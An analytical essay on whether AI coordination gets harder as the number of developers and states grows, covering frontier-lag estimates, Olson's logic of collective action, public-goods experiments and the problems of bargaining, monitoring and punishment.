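# Does coordination on AI get harder as the number of actors grows?

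## What the claim says and who the AI actors are

Coordination on artificial intelligence means that companies and states agree on limits or rules for how they build and use AI, and then keep to them. They might promise to test models before release, train new ones more slowly, or keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. Many people who worry about AI think such promises get harder to secure as more companies and states learn to build powerful systems. That belief added some urgency to the 2026 debate over slowing AI development, because if the number of parties is growing, it is better to settle terms now.

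Here, an AI actor is a company, state or other body whose choices could help or defeat a given agreement on AI. Who counts therefore depends on the agreement, and people who argue about "more actors" are often counting different things.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim looks like this:

1. Diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or run a given level of AI, adds actors over time.
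2. Each added actor makes an agreement harder to reach or to keep.
3. So agreement must come early, or it will not come at all.

People who write about AI safety often call the condition they fear "multipolarity". The word usually covers both more developers near the frontier of capability and shorter leads between them, but either can change without the other. Some of the best-known statements of the worry are about the shorter leads.

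Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that a "neck-and-neck race" between American and Chinese labs would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate "for fear of falling behind". It adds that the "window of opportunity" for securing an American lead of 12 to 24 months may not stay open long. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would gain from the policies it recommends. Even taken at face value, its argument depends much more on how close the labs are than on how many there are. It would apply fully to two evenly matched labs, but hardly at all to ten labs if one were years ahead.

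Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the same case in an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Amodei suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could use six months of it to make its own systems safe, but with no lead it would have no time to do so. He also said that American developers "can all be brought under the same law", so each can know that the others face the same rules. No such law binds the United States and China. On this account, five companies in one country are easier to coordinate than two rival states, so the number of parties alone doesn't determine how hard coordination is.

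It also doesn't follow that coordination will never happen just because it gets harder later. Other things change as the number of actors grows. In the same interview, Amodei judged the evidence of danger too weak to make two superpowers pause, but thought better evidence might change that. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, expects that a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. If that is right, an early agreement would have to satisfy fewer parties, but they would have less reason to sign it.

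### Counting by layer

In an early-2025 interview, Amodei estimated that three to five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and perhaps Meta and xAI) could make models at or near the frontier, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just joined them.

Almost two years later, the number of frontier developers, strictly defined, has not grown and stands at three. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scores from the research group Epoch AI fit that description. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for first on the group's capability index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than Google had been since February.

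The growth has come just behind the leaders. As early as November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that an increasing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. Gul speaks of "dozens" of Chinese firms with competitive models and names fifteen, from Alibaba and ByteDance to the phone maker Xiaomi. The most unusual is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. "Dozens" is probably too high if it means firms close to the frontier, since many firms maintain a family of models without being serious competitors. Anthropic's paper uses a list of 13 top Chinese labs. If American companies a step behind the leaders, such as xAI, Meta and Amazon, are also included, the total on Amodei's looser standard has risen from between four and six to roughly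 ten to twenty, depending on how close to the frontier a company must be to count.

Fewer states than developers are involved. Only American models have been at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so on the strictest reading one government has jurisdiction over the frontier developers. If close followers count, there are two such governments, the United States and China. Chatham House describes these two countries as far ahead of everyone else, together spending more on AI than the rest of the world.

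The chip layer also has few actors, but it involves other governments. Anthropic lists Nvidia, AMD, Micron, TSMC, Samsung and ASML among the companies whose technology makes advanced chips possible, and places the industry in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. China's main entrant is Huawei. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate in Anthropic's paper is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic chose these figures, and it campaigns for tighter controls. Even if the figures are heavily discounted for that reason, far fewer actors control computing capacity than know how to train a good model.

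Users of open-weight models are at the far end of the range. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Nobody knows how many users there are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March.

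### How far behind the followers are

A follower matters to an agreement if it could overtake the parties while they hold back, so it matters how far behind it is in time. Several groups, including Epoch AI, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured this lag by the age of the frontier model that a newcomer matches. AISI's study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two more detailed comparisons are Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). CAISI's most detailed work on the question is its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company.

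| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model against proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Two leading open-weight models, cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), overall capability | 6 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cyber skills, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
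| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The estimates vary partly because they measure different skills and partly because they compare different models. Raschka's figure nearly doubles if one counts only American open-weight models, because the leading one, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, was narrowing.

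Single model releases have shifted opinion more than the measurements justify. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the six-to-twelve-month lead American officials had relied on might have disappeared. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so on 20.

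Stanford's 2026 AI Index fits the table less well. According to Business Today (2026), its researchers declared the US–China performance gap "effectively closed", with the two countries trading the lead since early 2025 and the top American model ahead by just 2.7% in March 2026. China has never led on Epoch AI's index. The two indexes measure performance differently, and a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of months. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models came to 8 points on a scale where the leaders scored roughly 150 to 170 in 2026, or only about 5%. Months are the better unit for judging how long leaders could wait without losing their lead.

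Diffusion adds actors at any fixed level of capability. The number of companies that can match the best model of December 2025, for example, only goes up. But the number at the frontier has stayed at about three as the frontier has advanced. So the number of companies relevant to an agreement is growing if the agreement is about a fixed danger, but has been steady if it is about the pace of the leaders.

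### Different aims need different parties

If the aim is to slow the frontier, the parties that matter are those that set the pace now and those that would set it if the leaders stopped. A two-month pause would need only three American companies, and one government could bind them. In a year-long pause, given the lags above, a trailing developer that continued at its present speed would take the lead well before the end, so China's government and perhaps a dozen more companies would also have to take part.

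That arithmetic assumes followers can advance without relying on the leaders' models, which is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic also attributes it in part to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, followers would slow down too once the leaders stopped releasing anything new to copy, and the list of necessary parties would shrink again. Both the committee and Anthropic have policy reasons to stress this point, and no one has tested whether followers would in fact slow down.

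Common safety standards depend less on full participation. A developer that tests its models properly lowers the risk from those models whatever the others do, so an agreement among half the field still reduces risk. Coverage is currently poor. Anthropic reports that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Chatham House points out that most major AI companies have accepted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which shows that many parties can sign the same document, though the code is non-binding and heavily contested.

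A single defector does the most damage when the aim is to prevent misuse. AISI explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. CAISI similarly says that people who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its refusals, however well it resists hostile prompts. The number of relevant actors therefore depends on timing. Before a release, the decision lies with one company, and an agreement needs the dozen or so developers able to publish a dangerous model, but afterwards it would need everyone with the hardware to run it. The worry about diffusion therefore applies most directly to misuse, even though the number of frontier developers changes slowly.

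### The basic games

Social scientists explain why an extra party should make agreement harder by starting from what each party gains by cooperating. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a primer by de Neufville and Seth Baum, distinguishes situations where individual and common interests mostly align, such as building shared AI platforms, from competitive ones where they diverge, such as races.

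A public good is a benefit that nobody in a group can be excluded from, even if they didn't pay for it. If one lab publishes a way to make models more reliable, every lab can use it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek was welcome to copy Anthropic's safety methods. A lab that copied them while spending nothing on its own safety research would be free riding, which means benefiting from a good while others pay for it. De Neufville notes that interests are easier to align when suppliers can restrict a good to those who have paid. A testing service could similarly be restricted to labs that share their incident reports.

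A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. If two labs are choosing between two formats for incident reports and care only that their formats match, then both using the first format is an equilibrium, and so is both using the second, because a lab that switched alone would end up with a different format from the other.

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are both about temptation but differ in one respect. In this example, two developers can each spend three months testing a new model or rush it out. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

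| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3 | 4 |
| It rushes, the rival tests | 4 | 3 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |
| It tests, the rival rushes | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, rushing yields 4 and testing yields 3; if the rival rushes, rushing yields 1 and testing yields 0. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. This is the only equilibrium, and a promise to test does not change it unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

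In the assurance game, a developer prefers to test if its rival will test, perhaps because it fears an accident more than it wants the market. Both testing is now an equilibrium, but so is both rushing, because testing alone is still the worst outcome for a developer. Each developer's choice depends on the probability *p* that its rival tests. Testing is worth 4*p* and rushing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so testing is better when *p* is above one half. Here the developers need confidence in each other, and an agreement can hold without penalties if both believe in it.

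Which game the labs and states are in is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between them. Amodei describes evenly matched powers, each with strong economic and military reasons to push on, which is close to a prisoner's dilemma. He also said that really strong evidence of a threat to every country might change things, which implies that the payoffs could shift towards the assurance game.

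### Three things numbers might do

People who say that more actors are bad for coordination tend to run together three effects.

Having more developers increases the danger if there is no agreement. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a severe accident. With three developers, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With fifteen, it is about 26%. These numbers are made up and real accidents would not be independent, but the risk clearly rises with the number of developers. That is a reason to want an agreement. It does not make one harder to reach, and it might help by raising the stakes.

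Another is that agreement becomes harder to reach, because there are more interests to satisfy before anyone signs. Chatham House describes this problem at the United Nations, where negotiating by consensus risks producing only the weakest terms that everyone will accept. But by its account, the United States and China have failed to agree because of their own positions. Washington sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose, and Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Adding a third party might worsen this deadlock, but reducing the number of parties would not have resolved it.

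The last is that an agreement becomes harder to keep once it exists. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is the only problem, since both sides would willingly sign and then rush. Amodei observed that companies that had voluntarily adopted safety policies already differed in how far they complied. Those were a few firms in one country, watching each other closely. With fifteen developers in two countries, a breach would be harder to spot, and each developer might reasonably suspect that its own restraint made little difference overall.

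## Why larger groups may provide less of a shared good

A developer that doubts whether its own restraint matters is reasoning as the economist Mancur Olson expected members of large groups to. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) pointed out that people with a shared interest don't necessarily act together to advance it, even if they are all rational and agree on what would be good for them. This contradicted a belief then common across the social sciences. Olson's reason was that each member bears the full burden of its contribution but gets only its own share of the benefit.

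### Olson's argument

Suppose a good costs 10 to provide and is worth 100 to a group in total. If the group has five members who benefit equally, each gains 20. Any of them would be better off paying for the whole thing than going without, so somebody probably will. With twenty equal members, each gains only 5. Nobody will spend 10 to gain 5, so the group goes without something worth ten times its cost. But if one of the twenty gains 30 and the other nineteen split the remaining 70 equally, that member will pay the 10 and end up 20 ahead, and the others will get about 3.7 each without paying.

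Olson derived a general condition for when a member will provide the good alone. If the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, a member that receives a fraction *F* of the value will provide it alone if *FV* > *C*, or equivalently if *F* > *C*/*V*. In the example, *C*/*V* is one tenth, so a member with a fifth of the benefit would provide the good, as would the member with 30%, but a member with a twentieth would not. If all members benefit equally, the break-even point is a group of ten.

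Even a group that provides some of a shared good will usually provide too little. Suppose five labs all benefit from published safety research, and each unit of it is worth 2 to every lab, or 10 in total. The first unit anyone produces costs 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Together, the labs would want ten units. A lab acting alone would stop at two, because the third would cost it 3 and bring it only 2. Once those two units exist, the other labs have no reason to add any.

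If the members' stakes differ, the one with the largest stake contributes most of the resources. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries bear disproportionate shares of the cost of the United Nations and NATO. But a group with one very interested member is more likely to get any of the good than a group of the same size whose members have equal stakes.

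Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) describes his three types of group. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide some of the good alone. In an intermediate group, nobody gains that much, but one member's contribution still noticeably changes the amount provided. In a latent group, no contribution is noticeable, so nobody contributes unless somebody forces them to or offers them a separate reward.

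If a large group is simply one where no contribution is noticeable, as in that last definition, then "large groups fail" is close to being true by definition. Olson saw this and, as Oliver and Marwell recount, restated the claim as an empirical one, that the goods large groups want usually cost more than any single member's small share of the benefit. That could turn out to be false for a particular good.

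A group's type doesn't depend only on its size either. The five equal members above are a privileged group, but so are the twenty with one large member. The three or so frontier developers are far from latent, since the pace of the whole field would change if any of them slowed down. The people who download and run open-weight models fit the latent description much better. Olson's most pessimistic claim therefore applies mainly to agreements that would need those users to cooperate. For agreements among developers or governments, the relevant part of the theory is its milder claim about shrinking shares.

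### When shares do not shrink

When the group grew from five members to twenty, each member's gain fell from 20 to 5 because the total was fixed at 100. That assumption is right for a rival good, where each member's use leaves less for the others, but not for a non-rival good. For example, a twentieth lab can use a published safety method without taking anything from the other nineteen.

The earlier definition of public goods depends on whether anyone can be kept out, which is separate from rivalry. Every fleet can fish the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. So the condition Olson relied on most, that outsiders can't be excluded, doesn't determine whether each member's share shrinks as the group grows.

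If the good in the example is non-rival, each of the five members gains 20, and each of the twenty still gains 20 after fifteen more join. The total value is then 400, so *C*/*V* falls to one fortieth. Each member's share of the benefit is one twentieth, which is twice that. By Olson's inequality, any of the twenty would therefore pay for the good, and the group has four times as many potential payers as before.

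Olson was aware of the distinction. He concedes in a footnote that most of the goods his book discusses are largely non-rival, and he later separates "exclusive" goods from "inclusive" ones. Sales in a market are exclusive, so firms want their competitors gone. Lobbying groups seek inclusive goods, so they welcome new members, who share the costs without reducing what the others receive. But, as Oliver and Marwell complain, he never worked out how this distinction affected his claim about group size.

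Part of that claim still holds. In the earlier example, where each unit of safety research is worth 2 to each lab, 20 labs would jointly want 40 units instead of 10, but a lab acting alone would still stop at 2. The amount provided stays the same, while the shortfall grows from 8 units to 38. So a larger group can fall further short of what would be best for it without producing any less than a smaller one. This distinction matters for AI because the chance of an accident depends on how much safety work gets done, not on how far that falls below an ideal.

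### Three conditions for the opposite result

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed Olson's view of how the amount provided varies with group size. Chamberlin argued that each member contributes less as a group grows, but the total can still rise if the collective good is "normal", meaning that a member who sees the others contribute one more unit cuts its own contribution by less than one unit.

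Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would do 10 units of safety research if it were alone, and does half a unit less for every unit done by others. Two such labs settle at 6.7 units each, or 13.3 in total. Five labs settle at 3.3 each and 16.7 in total, and twenty at just under 1 each and 19 in total. With twenty labs, free riding is rampant and each lab does about nine tenths less than it would alone, but the field as a whole does more research. If each lab instead cut back one unit for every unit done by others, the total would stay at 10 however many joined. The total would fall only if labs cut back by more than one unit for every unit done by others.

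Oliver and Marwell asked whether the cost of a shared good rises with the number of people who enjoy it. In one of their examples, members of a university department must share computer terminals that cost $500 each. In a department of ten, buying one terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth, so only someone who values full access at more than $5,000 would buy it. In a department of a hundred, the figure is $50,000. Olson is right about goods like this. But when a good costs the same however many people use it, as a change in the law does, each extra beneficiary is another potential donor.

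They illustrate this with a network connection that one user must pay for in full. If each user has a 1% chance of being both rich and keen enough to do so, the chance that a group of *n* includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. Group size makes no difference in this model if the good is so expensive that nobody would ever pay for it.

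A larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagine users contributing to a $125 software package that everyone can then use. If every user will give exactly $5, it takes 25 of them, whatever the size of the group. If users will give different amounts that average $5, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can pay for it. In a group of 1,000 it takes 17, and in a group of 10,000 it takes 16, because larger groups contain more very generous people. Greater inequality in what people will give reduces the number further.

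Oliver and Marwell also cite a study of American campuses in the 1960s, which found that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations. This supports their model, but demonstrations are a fairly easy case for it, because they need only a minimum number of willing people and don't suffer if most students stay at home.

An accident is more likely with fifteen developers than with three for the same mathematical reason. The net effect of adding actors depends on whether one generous actor can supply the good or one careless actor can ruin it.

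*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) goes furthest, showing that larger groups can be more effective even when the good is entirely rival. In its model, several groups compete for a prize, such as a government decision in their favour, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Part of the prize is non-rival, so every member of the winning group enjoys it in full, and the members divide the rest equally.

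The result depends on two quantities. One, *θ*, is the fraction of a member's benefit that comes from the non-rival part. The other, *α*, is the elasticity of marginal cost: the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort goes up when a member's effort goes up by 1%. If *α* is constant, a group's chance of winning rises with its size whenever

*θ* ≥ 1 − *α*.

Suppose *α* is one half, the non-rival part is worth 5 to each member, and the group must divide a further 50. With five members, each gets 10 from the divisible part, so *θ* is one third, the condition fails, and a slightly larger group would do worse. With ten members, each gets 5 from the divisible part and *θ* reaches one half. Beyond that size, extra members help. If *α* is 1 or more, which includes any case where cost grows with the square of effort, the condition holds even for a prize with no non-rival part. Olson's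 result is guaranteed for groups of every size only if the prize is fully divisible and each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last.

When each extra unit of work burdens a person more than the last, large groups have an advantage because they can spread the work. If each person's burden equals their effort squared, one person who does ten units of work bears a burden of 100, while ten people who do one unit each bear a total of 10. But Esteban and Ray prove that when the prize is fully divisible, each member's expected payoff falls as the group grows, even if the group wins more often.

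How well this carries over to AI depends on whether contributions add up. Safety research budgets more or less do, as do lobbying efforts, which are the model's main subject, but restraint often doesn't. The cost of a pause probably rises steeply with its length, as customers and staff leave for rivals, which looks like a high *α*. If twelve companies each pause for a different month, however, they fall behind in turn without producing a year-long pause.

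### Rival and non-rival goods in AI

Avoiding a global catastrophe is a non-rival good, because one country's benefit from it doesn't reduce any other's. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the cost of its own precautions but can't capture most of the benefit. They also suggest that states may form a privileged group for some such goods. Their argument about companies is persuasive, but it already applies to two companies, so it doesn't by itself show that fifteen would do worse.

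In the earlier example, each developer has a 2% risk of causing an accident. Suppose testing would remove a developer's own risk, and an accident would cost every developer 1,000. With three developers, one that tests lowers the overall risk by 1.9 percentage points, which is worth 19 to it. With fifteen, it lowers the risk by 1.5 points, which is worth 15, because another developer is more likely to cause an accident anyway. Having five times as many developers weakens the incentive to test by only about a fifth. If testing costs 10, everyone tests in both cases. If it costs 17, they test when there are three developers but not when there are fifteen.

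The result is very different if one developer's caution just lets another take its place. Suppose the danger comes from a particular kind of system, and somebody will build it as soon as it becomes possible. If only one company can build it, that company's restraint removes the danger. If fifteen can, restraint by one of them removes almost none of it. Each would still lose 1,000 in a catastrophe but could do little alone to prevent one. Having more developers therefore weakens the incentive for restraint even though the good is perfectly non-rival. This is probably the strongest version of Olson's worry as it applies to AI, though it fits a race to a fixed capability much better than it fits ordinary accidents with each company's own products.

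Market share and a military lead are rival goods, since shares of a market always sum to 100% and the United States and China can't both be ahead. Olson's treatment of firms that hold back output to keep prices up applies quite directly to AI companies. A firm acting alone will hold back output only if its share of the industry's sales is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the industry loses when the price rises by 1%. If that elasticity is one quarter, a firm with a quarter of the market has a reason to hold back. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be one thousandth or less for any firm to have that reason. An understanding among AI companies to spend less on the race, purely to protect their profits, would be a good of this type, and more companies would make it harder to sustain.

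Most proposed agreements on AI mix the two kinds. The benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is non-rival, but the parties give up market share and military advantage to get it. An extra actor needn't reduce what the others gain from safety, but it can be one more competitor for both market share and military advantage.

Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures may also advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work. A lab that shares such a method supplies a non-rival good but also gives up part of its lead over rivals. It would therefore have good reason to keep the method to itself or share it with only a few trusted partners, and other developers would go without a method they could have used at no cost.

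### What experiments find

Economists have tested the effect of group size with a simple game. Each player receives some tokens in every round and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays only its owner. A token in the group account pays a smaller amount to every member, including the person who put it there. If a token pays 1 in the private account and 0.30 to each member in the group account, contributing it loses the contributor 0.70. But a group of four receives 1.2 in total from that token, and a group of a hundred receives 30. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

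The good in this game is non-rival as long as each member's return stays the same as the group grows. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) held that return constant to test the effect of group size alone. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. No laboratory could seat 100 people, so in most experiments the rounds were days apart and students earned extra credit, worth up to 3 points on a 100-point course grade. Ten experiments took place in a single sitting and paid cash. In the three of these with 40 players and a return of 0.30, players earned about $20 each.

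Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015), in *Cooperation in small groups*, suspected that earlier researchers had started with groups that were already too big, so they put 364 students at the University of Nottingham into groups of 2, 3, 4 and 8. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested the conditions Olson had thought hopeless. They linked four German laboratories over the internet and studied groups of up to 100 with returns as low as 0.02, in a project involving 5,160 people. All three teams mostly used ten rounds. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the tokens available.

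| Study | Return to each member per token | Average contribution by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 18%; 10: 26%; 40: 44%; 100: 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 4: 43%; 10: 44%; 40: 39%; 100: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.30 | 4: 11%; 8: 23% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 | 2: 72%; 3: 55%; 4: 65%; 8: 49% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.02 | 60: 11%; 100: 13% |
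| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 | 60: 20%; 100: 23% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.25 | 8: 27% |

When the return is low, larger groups contribute a larger share of their tokens. Experiments have found this repeatedly, contrary to what Olson's argument suggests. Nosenzo and colleagues also cite Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments, which found a positive effect of group size, though only at the 10% significance level. One likely reason is that players care somewhat about the total benefit they create, and each token creates much more of it in a large group.

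The results are less encouraging when returns are high. Isaac and colleagues found no difference between their group sizes, but Nosenzo and colleagues found that pairs cooperated most and groups of eight least. Their high-return groups all began at about the same level, with players contributing 71% to 77% of their tokens in the first round, but cooperation then fell faster in the larger groups. One explanation they discuss is that many people cooperate only while others do, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who won't.

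Experiments on competing firms show the same pattern. Nosenzo and colleagues describe work by Huck and others in which players acted as companies choosing how much to produce. Markets with two firms showed some collusion. With four or five firms, players competed harder and tended to produce even more than standard theory predicts. These results fit Olson's account, which should fit best here because profit in a market is a rival good. The AI frontier now has about this many companies, so the difference between two and four is more relevant than the difference between 40 and 100.

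Olson's argument depends on each member's share of the good shrinking as the group grows, so experiments that hold the return to each member constant leave out the effect he described. Weimann and colleagues more or less treat the results for large groups as a refutation of Olson. They found that groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of eight with a return of 0.25. A fairer test keeps the total value of a token constant and spreads it over more people, and the published figures allow a few such comparisons.

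In Isaac's experiments, a token was worth 3 in total both to groups of four with a return of 0.75 and to groups of ten with a return of 0.30. Contributions were 43% in the groups of four and 26% in the groups of ten. In the German experiments, a token was worth 2 in total to groups of eight with a return of 0.25 and to groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, and contributions were 27% and 13%. Both comparisons support Olson, but when a token was worth 30 in total, Isaac's groups of 40 and 100 contributed about the same, 39% and 40%. Spreading the same total benefit over more people seems to reduce cooperation when the group has little to gain from it, and to matter little when the potential gains are huge.

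Contributions also fell steadily over the rounds, which the averages don't show. In the German groups of 60 and 100 with an individual return of only 0.02, contributions started at 26% and 32%, well above the zero Olson predicted. By the tenth round they had fallen to 3% and 4%, close to what he predicted. Contributions fell in small groups too, though the groups of eight were still contributing 13% at the end.

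### From students to companies and states

The stakes in these games are very low. Players in the German experiments earned about 15 euros for an hour and a half, and in the American ones a contributed token cost its owner a fraction of a cent. With so little money at stake, it is easy to be generous or to contribute out of curiosity about what will happen. A company that delays a model may lose billions of dollars, and its managers answer to investors who don't share their satisfaction in contributing. The surprisingly high contributions of large groups are therefore weak evidence of how much AI companies would give up voluntarily, and if anything are likely to overstate it.

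Anonymity probably biases the results the other way. Nosenzo and colleagues didn't let players communicate or learn who was in their group. Those players did see what each member had contributed, but players in the German experiments saw only the average. Nobody could earn a reputation that lasted beyond the session. Governments and AI companies know each other by name, negotiate in advance, and will still be dealing with each other in later years, so they have reasons to cooperate that the players lacked. Given both biases, applying any particular percentage to AI would be a mistake. The comparisons between group sizes are safer, because stakes and anonymity were the same for small and large groups, but they still assume that group size has the same effect when more is at stake.

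It is less clear whether other differences help or hinder coordination on AI. The players in most of these experiments were equal, whereas AI actors vary enormously in size, and Olson and his critics agree that inequality helps groups provide a shared good. The players also knew exactly what a token would return, but AI companies and governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so some may believe that the shared good is worth very little.

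Timing may matter as much as any of these. Isaac and colleagues ran a few games with 40 or 60 rounds instead of ten, and found that cooperation decayed more slowly when more rounds remained. In the 60-round game, players contributed 51% of their tokens at the start and 19% at the end. They seem to have thought cooperating was more worthwhile while others still had time to reciprocate. AI companies don't play a fixed number of rounds, which should help. But a company that expects one decisive breakthrough in the next year or two may behave as though the last round is close, however many rivals it has.

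## How numbers affect bargaining, monitoring and punishment

Even if every company and state wants an agreement, they still have to negotiate it, find out whether the others are keeping it, and punish those that aren't. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that all three tasks get harder as the number of parties grows. Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean that there is no higher authority to enforce the parties' promises. This is true of the United States and China in any deal on AI, but not of three American companies, which share a government and its courts.

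### Bargaining

If every party has to settle terms with every other, the work grows with the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* parties. Three parties make 3 pairs, ten make 45, thirty make 435, and the 193 member states of the United Nations make 18,528. In July 2026, the UN opened a dialogue in Geneva that, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, was the first international AI forum to include all 193.

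Delegates usually work from a single draft under a chair, so the number of conversations grows roughly in line with the number of parties. But every party still has to consent. If each independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given text, three will all accept it 86% of the time, ten 60% of the time and thirty only 21%. According to Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, many governments insist on large forums because they don't want a few powerful states to decide for them, and the reliance on consensus then brings delay and deadlock. For example, the Doha round of world trade talks failed, and the treaty on pandemic preparedness took lengthy negotiations.

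Oye contrasts the crises of 1962 and 1914. In 1962, only the United States and the Soviet Union had to cooperate to avoid a nuclear war over Cuba, and they did. In 1914, the European powers had a much harder time working out who mattered, what each wanted and which deal would suit them all. The comparison suggests that cooperation is easier with fewer actors, but the leaders of 1962 also knew what a nuclear war would do to their own countries, which must have helped.

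Adding parties can sometimes make it easier to agree on terms. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, accept that larger groups negotiate more slowly, but point out that they can also make it easier to settle who gets what. Two rivals may refuse a deal that benefits both because each fears the other would gain more. In a larger group, falling behind one member matters less, and a state that does badly out of one bargain can do well out of another. A larger group would help more with AI if capability were spread more evenly. At a United Nations session, a co-chair counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. With nearly nine tenths of the models coming from two countries, extra members would do little to ease the rivalry between them.

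### Monitoring and punishment

In an agreement between two developers, each knows whether it has cheated, so to an honest developer any sign of a breach points to the other. In a group of fifteen, an honest developer has fourteen suspects.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose monitors wrongly accuse any given innocent party in 1% of months. The chance of at least one false accusation within a year is then about 30% with three parties and 84% with fifteen. An agreement that collapses at the first accusation would probably not survive its first year with fifteen members, even if all of them kept their word.

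Some disputes would be about what counts as a breach. Oye's example is détente, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of basic principles but had very different ideas of what would violate it. Oye also expects larger groups to be more varied, and so more likely to include a member that cares little about the future or whose government is too weak at home to respond when others cheat.

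The simplest punishment between two parties is tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. If one lab rushes a release, the other rushes its next one, and both can go back to testing afterwards. This works well because only the offender suffers. Oye considers twenty prisoners instead of two, where a confession by any of them can convict them all. A prisoner who retaliates by confessing in the next round also harms the eighteen who kept quiet. Some of them may retaliate in turn, so cooperation can break down even though only one prisoner wanted to cheat.

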